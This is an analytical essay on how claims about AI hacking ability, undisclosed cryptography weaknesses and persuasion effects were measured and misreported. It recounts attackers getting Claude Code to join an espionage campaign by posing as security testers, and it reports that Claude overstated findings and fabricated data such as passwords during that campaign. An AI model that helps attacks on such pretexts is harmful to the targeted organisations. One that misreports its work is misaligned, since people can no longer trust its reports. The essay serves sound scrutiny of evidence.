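Carlini and colleagues recognised that withholding the details made their claims hard to verify, so they published about 15 hashes. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters (56 in this case). The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

Publishing a document's hash lets a company commit itself to the document without showing it to anyone. The company writes a report on a bug, computes the report's hash and publishes only the hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the report. Once the developers have fixed the bug, the company publishes the report, and anyone can check whether its hash matches. The company can't quietly substitute a better report, because finding two documents with the same 224-bit hash would take around 2^112 attempts,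 or about 5 × 10^33.

A matching hash proves that the company had the document when the hash appeared, but not that the document is any good. Carlini and colleagues said in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A hash can't prove a total either, so 15 hashes did little to support a claim about thousands of bugs.

People can also cheat by publishing many hashes and revealing only the documents that suit them. For example, someone could publish a hashed prediction for each possible winner of a football match, then reveal only the correct one. Anthropic reduced this problem by promising to reveal every document it had hashed, no later than 135 days after reporting the bug to the software's developers.

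Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of 7,349 hashes, in which withdrawn entries remain visible. But the date beside each hash comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic notes that this date can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. Proving when a commitment existed therefore requires a copy of the page that someone else saved at the time.

### Testing the model without seeing the bugs

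Outsiders couldn't count the bugs in April, but a few could test Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, and it succeeded 73% of the time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was also the first model to take over all of "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated company network. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%, though one complete run is enough to show that the model can do it.

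The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the institute had found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The institute hadn't tested the model on a hardened network, so its results didn't support this reassuring claim.

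These results are already a poor guide to the best models. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models have now solved the institute's hardest simulation, in which the designers had planted no flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on each skill and reached different conclusions about the two.

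For exploits, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored in April roughly what the trend since early 2025 predicted for November, a lead of about seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval is well above zero.

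Anthropic's own tests agree. It asked two of its models to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. (The test setup lacked the browser's sandbox, a protective layer that a real attacker would also have to escape.)

The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for the search, so the increase could have come from more searching, even without any improvement in the ability to find flaws.

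Researchers would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget on the same code to separate skill from effort. One of Anthropic's internal tests came fairly close, giving each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while the newer Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. This suggests that Mythos Preview is about twice as good at causing crashes. But many crashes aren't serious security flaws, and the budgets weren't equal if one model costs more per run.

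Sceptics pointed to curl, a widely used data transfer program that is among the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

That is a fair judgement about curl, but curl is a poor test for comparing two strong models. If the earlier tools had already removed nearly all the flaws, a very good model and an even better one would both find almost nothing. Epoch AI thought the earlier tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview would have found. Nobody can know this without running Mythos Preview on the code from before the clean-up.

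The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If so, those flaws were within reach of older technology. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is far easier than finding it in a whole program, and a model that flagged all code as flawed would also flag every real flaw. A useful comparison would count the real flaws and false alarms each model reports when it searches a whole program. Epoch AI suspected that the practical gain lay here. Both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare remarked that Mythos Preview produced few false alarms, which saves reviewers a lot of time.

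### The record in November

Anthropic also publishes a running count of what has happened to the bugs its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate bugs | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, mostly without outside review |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of the candidates |
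| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed, including bugs already reported by others and bugs the developers may never fix |
| Reported to developers after review | 1,862 | |
| Reported to developers without outside review | 3,225 | Possibly some false positives |
| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 | Any reply to a report |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of the 5,087 reported |

The count covers a year's work by all Claude models, so it can't show how many bugs Mythos Preview had found by April. Opus 4.6 alone had found more than 500, according to IAPS.

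Even so, the record makes "thousands" much more credible. In April the claim depended on extrapolating from 198 reports, but now about 6,000 bugs would be real even if every unreviewed candidate turned out to be false. The support for "zero-day" and "high-severity" is weaker, because developers already knew about some of the 6,009 and the total includes bugs of every severity. Just over half of the programme's roughly 95 public entries in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities were rated high or critical. If the same were true of all the confirmed bugs, more than 3,000 would be serious, but the public entries aren't a random sample either.

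The 94.2% figure has the same weakness as the 89% figure, because Anthropic still gives priority to the bugs that look most serious. The much larger sample reduces the error from chance to about half a percentage point, but it doesn't correct for that selection. Multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% therefore wouldn't give a reliable count of vulnerabilities. Dividing 629 by 37,966 doesn't show that fewer than 2% of the bugs were real either, because most of the candidates haven't reached developers yet, and patches take time to write.

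In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were checking every bug report before Anthropic sent it out, and warned that this might have to change. By November, 63% of the reports had gone to developers without that outside check, in some cases because the developers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic says this on the page that gives the count, but anyone who quotes the April post today would give a false impression.

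The record covers only open-source software, so it can't settle the claim about "every major operating system and every major web browser", some of which are closed. It does include several flaws in Linux and one in the operating system FreeBSD. Carlini and colleagues had described the FreeBSD flaw in April, and it let an attacker anywhere on the internet take over certain servers. For the closed systems, the public has only Anthropic's statements and a few hashes. However, Anthropic's partners in the programme included Apple, Google and Microsoft, the companies best placed to contradict the claim.

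### The charge of marketing

Critics said Anthropic had exaggerated to promote itself. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that no catastrophe had followed when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI explained that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which could hardly show a large difference in ability. The absence of a catastrophe in the month after GPT-5.5's release is also weak evidence about a stronger model.

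Anthropic had something to gain. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how good it is, and the announcement included the price partners would pay once their free credits ran out. This is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Epoch AI checked and concluded that the abilities weren't just "hype".

The critics were right that a count of bugs, however large, doesn't show that a model is much better at finding them than its predecessors, and Anthropic offered the count as its main evidence. But they were wrong to infer that there had been no leap, because there is strong evidence that the model was much better at developing exploits. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that, inside Anthropic, they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into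 complete attacks. The widely repeated bug count therefore measured the skill in which the model's advance was least certain. "Two exploits before, 181 now" would have been a better headline because it compares the new model with an old one.

### Weaknesses that nobody would name

Outsiders could check even less of the joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 5 December 2026. The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods wherever they use them, rather than correct one faulty program. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They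 also brought forward their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

They didn't name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery, and they had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. The case for secrecy is strong, because naming an algorithm would show codebreakers where to look long before most organisations could replace it.

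Readers also can't tell how large the weaknesses are. Cryptographers usually measure a cipher's security by the number of steps needed to break it, and a common standard is 2^128. They may call a cipher "broken" if somebody finds any method that needs clearly fewer steps. The table shows how different reductions would help an attacker whose computers could carry out a billion billion steps per second.

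| Steps needed | Time to break one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About two weeks |

The second row would be an astonishing mathematical result with no practical danger yet, and the third would be an emergency for anyone with powerful enemies. The companies' statement is compatible with the second row, and perhaps with something nearer the third if the attack needs rare and expensive machines.

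### What officials confirmed

The US government had issued its own warning three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in The Record that three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had said AI companies' discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

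Some people found these messages hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) leaves out part of the NSA's sentence, so the agency appears to call the discoveries alone "a significant threat to cryptographic systems". The full sentence, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), applies those words to the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". This resolves most of the contradiction, because the NSA was describing two dangers together to people who must keep secrets for decades, while the three agencies were denying only a threat that was both immediate and widespread.

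Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC's confirmation is much better evidence than a company's word. But the British and American statements aren't fully independent, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels and the public can't see how it checked the claim.

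In a third official statement, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this appears to refer to theoretical work Anthropic had published on 30 November, not to the secret findings. Anthropic and OpenAI did give the same reassurance about the secret findings, but anyone who cites NIST for it is probably citing the wrong document.

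### How people filled the gap

No algorithm had been named, so experts looked for clues. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) studied which methods the NSA wanted operators to replace and which it would temporarily tolerate. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) read the same list "with less confidence", because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the methods it now tolerated. Hurst's objection is a good one, because the list is poor evidence of a new attack if it would have looked much the same without one.

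Valsorda may still be right. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method in use, were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one common curve, P-256, was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. By 4 December, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) described a probable weakness in P-256 as "the consensus", but its answer to how badly the curve is affected was "No idea". Most of this consensus came from a few people with hints or anonymous sources, and the citations never lead to any data.

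Others were too reassuring. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This was true of the public evidence, but the people who held the evidence had already said they were keeping it secret, so readers could infer almost nothing from its absence in public.

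Headlines about the companies' statement were mostly reasonable. *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026) left out the word "some". CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (2026) put the reassurance in quotation marks, showing that it came from the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) led with the deadline, one of the few things in the statement that the public will be able to check. Newsweek's headline about the US warning a few days earlier, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto), was worse. It presented the warning as being about quantum computers, although the news was a discovery that added to that older concern.

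Investors watched the price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership. Constantin (2026) reported in The Next Web that the price had hit a two-year low by 3 December, after the NSA's warning. Around the time of the joint statement, it rose by about 3%, from $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then fell back by mid-afternoon. Anthropic and OpenAI had not said whether Bitcoin's mathematics was affected, so these movements are evidence of what traders feared or hoped, not of what the researchers had found.

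The companies could have made their statement checkable later by including a hash of a full description of the weaknesses, as Anthropic had done for software bugs in April. Once organisations had replaced the affected algorithms, the companies could have published the description, and anyone could have judged whether "no immediate threat" was a fair summary of what they knew on 5 December. The description would have needed to include random text, because otherwise an attacker could have hashed short guesses such as "P-256 is broken" and looked for a match. The companies would also have needed a hash function that their discoveries hadn't weakened.

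## Cyber percentages and what they counted

Anthropic and OpenAI gave no figure for how badly their discoveries weaken encryption. Many other claims about AI and hacking include a percentage, but people often repeat it without saying what it is a percentage of. "80% of attacks" could mean 80% of all the attacks in the world, or four of the five that a company examined. Three widely repeated figures from 2024 and 2025 are between 80% and 90%, and none is a percentage of what most readers would assume.

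### 87% of fifteen flaws

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the vulnerabilities they tested, or 13 of 15.

All 15 flaws were already public. The researchers gave GPT-4 the official description of each one, along with tools such as a web browser and a command line. Without the descriptions, it exploited one of the 15, or 7%, so its success depended heavily on somebody else having found and described the flaw. A flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. With the descriptions, single attempts worked only 40% of the time.

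The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities had more than 200,000 entries, and the 15 tested weren't a random sample of them. Fang and colleagues chose flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce, which ruled out many others. Even for a random sample, 13 successes out of 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%.

The study also tested GPT-3.5, several open models and two standard scanning tools. They exploited none of the 15 vulnerabilities, so GPT-4 could clearly do something that they couldn't. The Register reported in its headline that GPT-4 could exploit real vulnerabilities by reading security advisories, which was close to the study's finding. Dark Reading's headline said it could exploit most vulnerabilities that way, which treats 15 chosen flaws as if they represented all of them.

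Models have since far surpassed this result. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them without being given a description.

### 80.83% of ten gangs' attacks

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI-enabled groups were behind 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%. Two people at the MIT Sloan School of Management's cybersecurity centre and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, wrote the paper.

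The researchers didn't report checking each attack for signs of AI. They labelled certain groups as AI users and counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven. If a gang used a chatbot once to correct the grammar in an email, all its attacks would count. They also didn't explain how a group earned the label. The reference beside Akira, a group with 314 attacks, is a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the year after the attacks they counted.

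Siegel and colleagues presented the denominator, 2,811, as the total number of recorded attacks in 2023 and 2024. But a later table in the same paper lists ten groups by year, and their 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811. Eight of the groups account for the 2,272 "AI-enabled" attacks, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539. So the 80.83% appears to be the share of the ten groups' 2024 attacks that eight of them carried out. It leaves out all other groups, including Clop, which the paper uses as an example of AI-powered ransomware.

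The heading above that table calls all ten groups "AI associated". The result depends entirely on which groups get the label:

| Groups counted as using AI | Attacks in 2024 | Share of the 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, following the table's heading | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight in the paper's main statistics | 2,272 | 80.83% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

FunkSec is in the last row because its label has some outside support. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, analysts judged that the group had probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. But 2.6% isn't a good estimate of AI use in ransomware either. It has the same faulty denominator, and using it this way requires assuming that every FunkSec attack used AI and no other attack did.

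### From "utilizing" to "powered by"

Siegel and colleagues wrote in the body of the paper that the attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", which gives at least a hint of the method. In the executive summary, they wrote instead that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". As with the MIT classroom exercise on pandemics, the researchers made the strongest claim themselves, before any journalist read their work.

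Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) told the centre's members researchers had determined that 80% of attacks "are now powered by AI", which put the finding in the present tense. MIT Sloan then ran an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

In the trade press, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) repeated "powered by" and said the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* added a second unsupported claim, since nobody had shown that the other 20% of attacks were free of AI. Play and Medusa fell into that 20% only because they weren't on the list of eight. By the time the figure reached marketing copy, in Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), 80% of "current" attacks were said to be using AI to "automate,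 personalize, and amplify their destructive reach".

### The withdrawal

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported his objection that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without offering any evidence. He said he monitored many of these groups and knew the claim was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that the definition amounted to groups being "known to use AI for anything in any capacity". He had also tracked many of the groups and said they had not used it.

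Hutchins added that several of the groups had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. This doesn't affect the count, because the defunct groups are mentioned only as illustrations and aren't among the eight. But it shows how loosely Siegel and colleagues used the term. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware from 2017, as examples of "AI-powered" attacks.

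Readers can't check Beaumont's and Hutchins's private monitoring either, and someone watching a gang's attacks could easily miss that it had drafted its emails with a chatbot. Their statements that particular gangs did not use AI are therefore less certain than they sound. But Beaumont and Hutchins didn't need to prove that the gangs didn't use AI, because Siegel and colleagues had published a figure with two decimal places and it was up to them to show where it came from.

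MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that companies could prepare, and that "we should find a way to measure it". The last point is sensible but hard to reconcile with the paper, which had apparently already measured it. TechRadar's article on this said that "several outlets" had cited the figure. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* pointed out that the same TechRadar reporter had written the "Only 20%" story.

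Critics also saw a possible conflict of interest. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. Beaumont had first described it as a technical advisory board, which usually has less power than a board of directors. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the company, as the title page disclosed. The paper also recommended AI-driven risk assessment and cited Safe Security's own website. A company that sells protection against AI attacks benefits if people think most attacks use AI, but the addition above shows what was wrong with the figure, regardless of motive.

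MIT Sloan also rewrote its article, which is now *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, by Zach Church. It gives no percentage and says only that AI "is being used regularly in cyberattacks". An editor's note says the article no longer refers to a working paper "that is being updated", and the note still said this in May 2026. It doesn't explain what was wrong with the figure to people who had already quoted it. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61*, for the last quarter of 2025, mentioned neither the paper nor a correction.

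However, the centre has begun work on the problem Siegel described. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026) announced a €700,000 grant, shared with the University of Twente and the Disem Institute, for a project that will use large malware collections to tell AI-driven threats from conventional ones.

### 80 to 90% of the work in one campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a much better document. It describes a single operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms and to be testing defences.

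Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out "80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". The figure is neither a success rate nor a share of all attacks. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. If a handful means five, the attackers got into about 17% of their targets.

Anthropic based the estimate on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but it didn't define a unit of tactical work, and the percentage depends heavily on the unit. Anthropic gave approximate timings for two tasks. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share of these tasks was between 86% and 99%. But in the same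 campaign, people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided what data to take, so Claude's share of those decisions was zero.

The range is also wider than it looks. If people would otherwise have done all the work themselves, a team that still does 20% of it can run five times as many operations (1 ÷ 0.2), and one that does only 10% can run ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because attackers already had ordinary software that automates part of the job. The campaign relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools directed by Claude, and there was no comparison group to show how the same people would have done without Claude.

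In the full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it told them. Anthropic didn't explain whether the 80 to 90% included the work behind these false results.

Anthropic's shorter summary of the case, published under the same title, describes the 80 to 90% as a share "of the campaign" rather than of the tactical work. That sounds as if it includes choosing the targets and building the system that ran Claude. The summary also says that Claude "occasionally" invented passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were public, and leaves out the statement that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings. It keeps the conclusion that such errors are an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

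The summary originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate perhaps a thousand times lower. The error mattered because speed was part of the evidence that Claude was working on its own. The corrected rate still supports that conclusion, since no person could type several requests a second. Unlike MIT Sloan's editor's note, Anthropic's correction at the foot of the page shows readers exactly what was wrong.

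Other accounts changed the denominator again. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) described Claude as automating 80–90% "of the intrusion lifecycle", which could mean it handled eight or nine stages out of ten. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* wrote that AI and criminal ransomware services were enabling states "to automate up to 90% of intrusions". This is probably Anthropic's figure, which was a share of the work in one campaign, but ISACA's wording makes it sound like a share of all intrusions.

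Outside researchers questioned whether the account was credible. According to Infosecurity Magazine, their main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Some also argued that most security products would have caught the open-source tools the attackers used.

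The first complaint is fair, because without those traces outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for both the campaign and the percentage. But the missing evidence doesn't show that the campaign was invented, and Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and affected organisations. The second complaint is weaker, because an attack that security products usually catch could still succeed a handful of times in about 30 attempts. It's a better argument against Anthropic's description of the operation as "highly sophisticated".

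### When unrelated figures agree

A fourth figure appeared in October 2025, shortly before Anthropic's. Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025) reported the security firm ReliaQuest's finding that 80% of the gangs it observed renting out ransomware to other criminals were offering "automation or other AI tools". This is a share of gangs, not attacks, and it counts what they advertise rather than what their customers use. The wording could also cover ordinary automation without AI.

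The four headline percentages were shares of different things: chosen software flaws, attacks by ten gangs, the work in one spying campaign, and the gangs in one company's records. They therefore don't confirm one another, though someone who read all four headlines could easily have concluded that several independent teams had reached the same answer. Averaging the figures would be meaningless, and if one had been 8%, it wouldn't have contradicted the others.

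Leaving out the denominator misleads readers more than leaving out most other caveats, because the percentage still looks complete. Readers can tell that "AI may help some attackers" is vague, but the decimals in "80.83%" suggest a careful count. Stating what each figure was a share of would have prevented most of the errors here. "Of 15 known flaws, GPT-4 exploited 13 when given a description" is short enough, or nearly short enough, for a headline. "Of the attacks by ten gangs, 81% were by gangs we believe have used AI" probably wouldn't have been used as one.

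### What incident reports support in 2026

Beaumont also wrote, as quoted by Pixel Envy, that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He based this on incident responders' records, which were better evidence than the MIT paper had, but the claim is no longer true. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) summarises a July 2026 report by the security company NCC Group on Jadepuffer, an AI-driven threat that can scout a network, steal passwords, spread, copy data and encrypt systems without a person controlling each step. It can also change its approach when something fails.

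Such an attack can also go badly for the criminals. ZeroFox said that the program generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Even a victim who paid would almost certainly not have recovered the files. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's own documentation. Sysdig, another security company, suggested that the model might have taken the address from its training data by mistake, or that the attackers might have chosen it on purpose. The attackers returned to the same compromised system about three weeks after the first break-in.

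One well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that such attacks are "not a thing", but it can't show how common they are. The same is true of the spying campaign Anthropic reported and the cases in its September 2026 misuse report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds more broadly that criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI, but that finding doesn't support a percentage of all attacks either.

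Part of the difficulty is that nobody sees the whole attack. An AI company can read what its own users asked for, but it often can't see what happened on the victim's network, and it sees nothing if the attackers use somebody else's model. Investigators called in after an attack can examine the network but not the attacker's screen. Malware collections, like those in the new MIT project, may reveal code that a model wrote or that calls a model while it runs, but not whether a chatbot helped choose the victim. SentinelOne, which tracks ransomware groups, describes the field's understanding of how attackers use language models as "severely limited" in *LLMs & Ransomware*.

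Suppose incident responders examine 200 attacks. They find good evidence of AI use in 20 and good evidence against it in 30, and can't tell for the other 150. The true share that used AI could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the unclear cases did, to 85%, if all of them did. A company that reported only the clear cases would say 40%. Labeling attacks gang by gang, as in the MIT paper, could produce almost any figure between 10% and 85%, and reporting that figure to two decimal places wouldn't make it more accurate.

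Responders could narrow that range by recording separately whether AI wrote a message, wrote code or ran part of the attack, since running part of an attack leaves more traces than writing a message. They would also have to publish the number of unclear cases. Until they do, the public would learn more from a count such as "we found AI running the attack in 3 of the 200 incidents we investigated this year" than from any percentage of "ransomware".

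## Persuasion effects and how their size is reported

Unlike the cyber percentages, persuasion results usually have a clear denominator, but they often reach the public as ratios. The most widely repeated ratio is an odds ratio, which reporters mistook for a ratio of probabilities.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. If the chance of some outcome with a human debater is *p* and the odds ratio is *r*, the chance with the model is

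*r* × *p* / (1 − *p* + *r* × *p*)

When *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.812, the result is 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. The model therefore raises a 50% chance by about 14 points, making the outcome 1.29 times as likely. The 95% interval for the increase in odds, 26.0% to 160.7%, corresponds to a chance between 56% and 72%. The same odds ratio adds less when the starting chance is very low or very high, raising 10% to 17% and 90% to 94%.

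Salvi and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human "64.4% of the time" when the two were not equally persuasive. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* dropped the words "of the time" and reported that the AI was 64.4% more persuasive. Aliyeva (2025), in *GPT-4 neural network provides more convincing answers than humans during dialogue*, likewise called it 64% more effective.

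The first version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had fewer participants and reported a figure of 81.7%. DailyAI reworded this as "81.7% more likely to convince", and The Decoder wrote in *A personalized chatbot is more likely to change your mind* that GPT-4 had increased agreement "by a remarkable 81.7 percent". The table shows what some of these wordings would mean for someone with a 50% chance of being persuaded by a human.

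| Wording | Chance with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Odds 81.2% higher | 64% |
| 64.4% more persuasive | 82% |
| 81.7% more likely to convince | 91% |

Even "64.4% of the time" leaves out ties, which are common on the five-point scale participants used. If 40% of comparisons were ties, for instance, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39% of all comparisons and behind in 21%.

### Ten minutes on school uniforms

The study had 900 American participants and 600 debates. In 150 of the debates, participants faced GPT-4, which had their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and covered a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement before and after.

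The researchers randomly assigned each person a side to argue. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move further towards their assigned side. Part of GPT-4's advantage in persuasion may therefore be that it avoided pushing people towards the side they were arguing, as human opponents did. In a simpler analysis, which Salvi and colleagues considered statistically less suitable but easier to understand, the difference was 0.36 points on the scale from 1 to 5.

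Without the personal data, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people. The odds were 21.9% higher, with an interval from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. PsyPost's headline, *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, leaves out this condition, although the article does report that the effect was not significant on highly polarising topics. The estimate for those topics was still 64.2% higher odds, with an interval from 14.7% lower to 216.1% higher, so the result doesn't show that people with strong opinions are safe from persuasion.

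The second version's title replaced "Large Language Models" with "GPT-4", which is more accurate because GPT-4 was the only model tested. Salvi and colleagues also described the work as a proof of concept "rather than a realistic evaluation of their persuasiveness in the wild", but few of the headlines mentioned this.

### Points on a scale

Effects in the largest experiments are reported in points, which are harder to misread. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the effect was the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. Averaged across versions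 of the AI, the effect was 9.4 points. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, it was 11.8.

The abstract instead gives percentages, reporting that prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 27% and extra training by as much as 51%. The 27% is the increase from 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, when the model was told only to be persuasive, to 10.60 points, when it was told to rely on facts and evidence. Someone who read only the abstract might mistake this 2.3-point increase for one of 27 points.

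In the manuscript accepted by the journal *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues printed the starting value beside most of these gains, so readers can see at once what a percentage is a percentage of. (One slip remains. A conversation with GPT-4o beat a written message by 2.94 points, which the manuscript calls 41% of the message's 6.1 points. It is 48%.)

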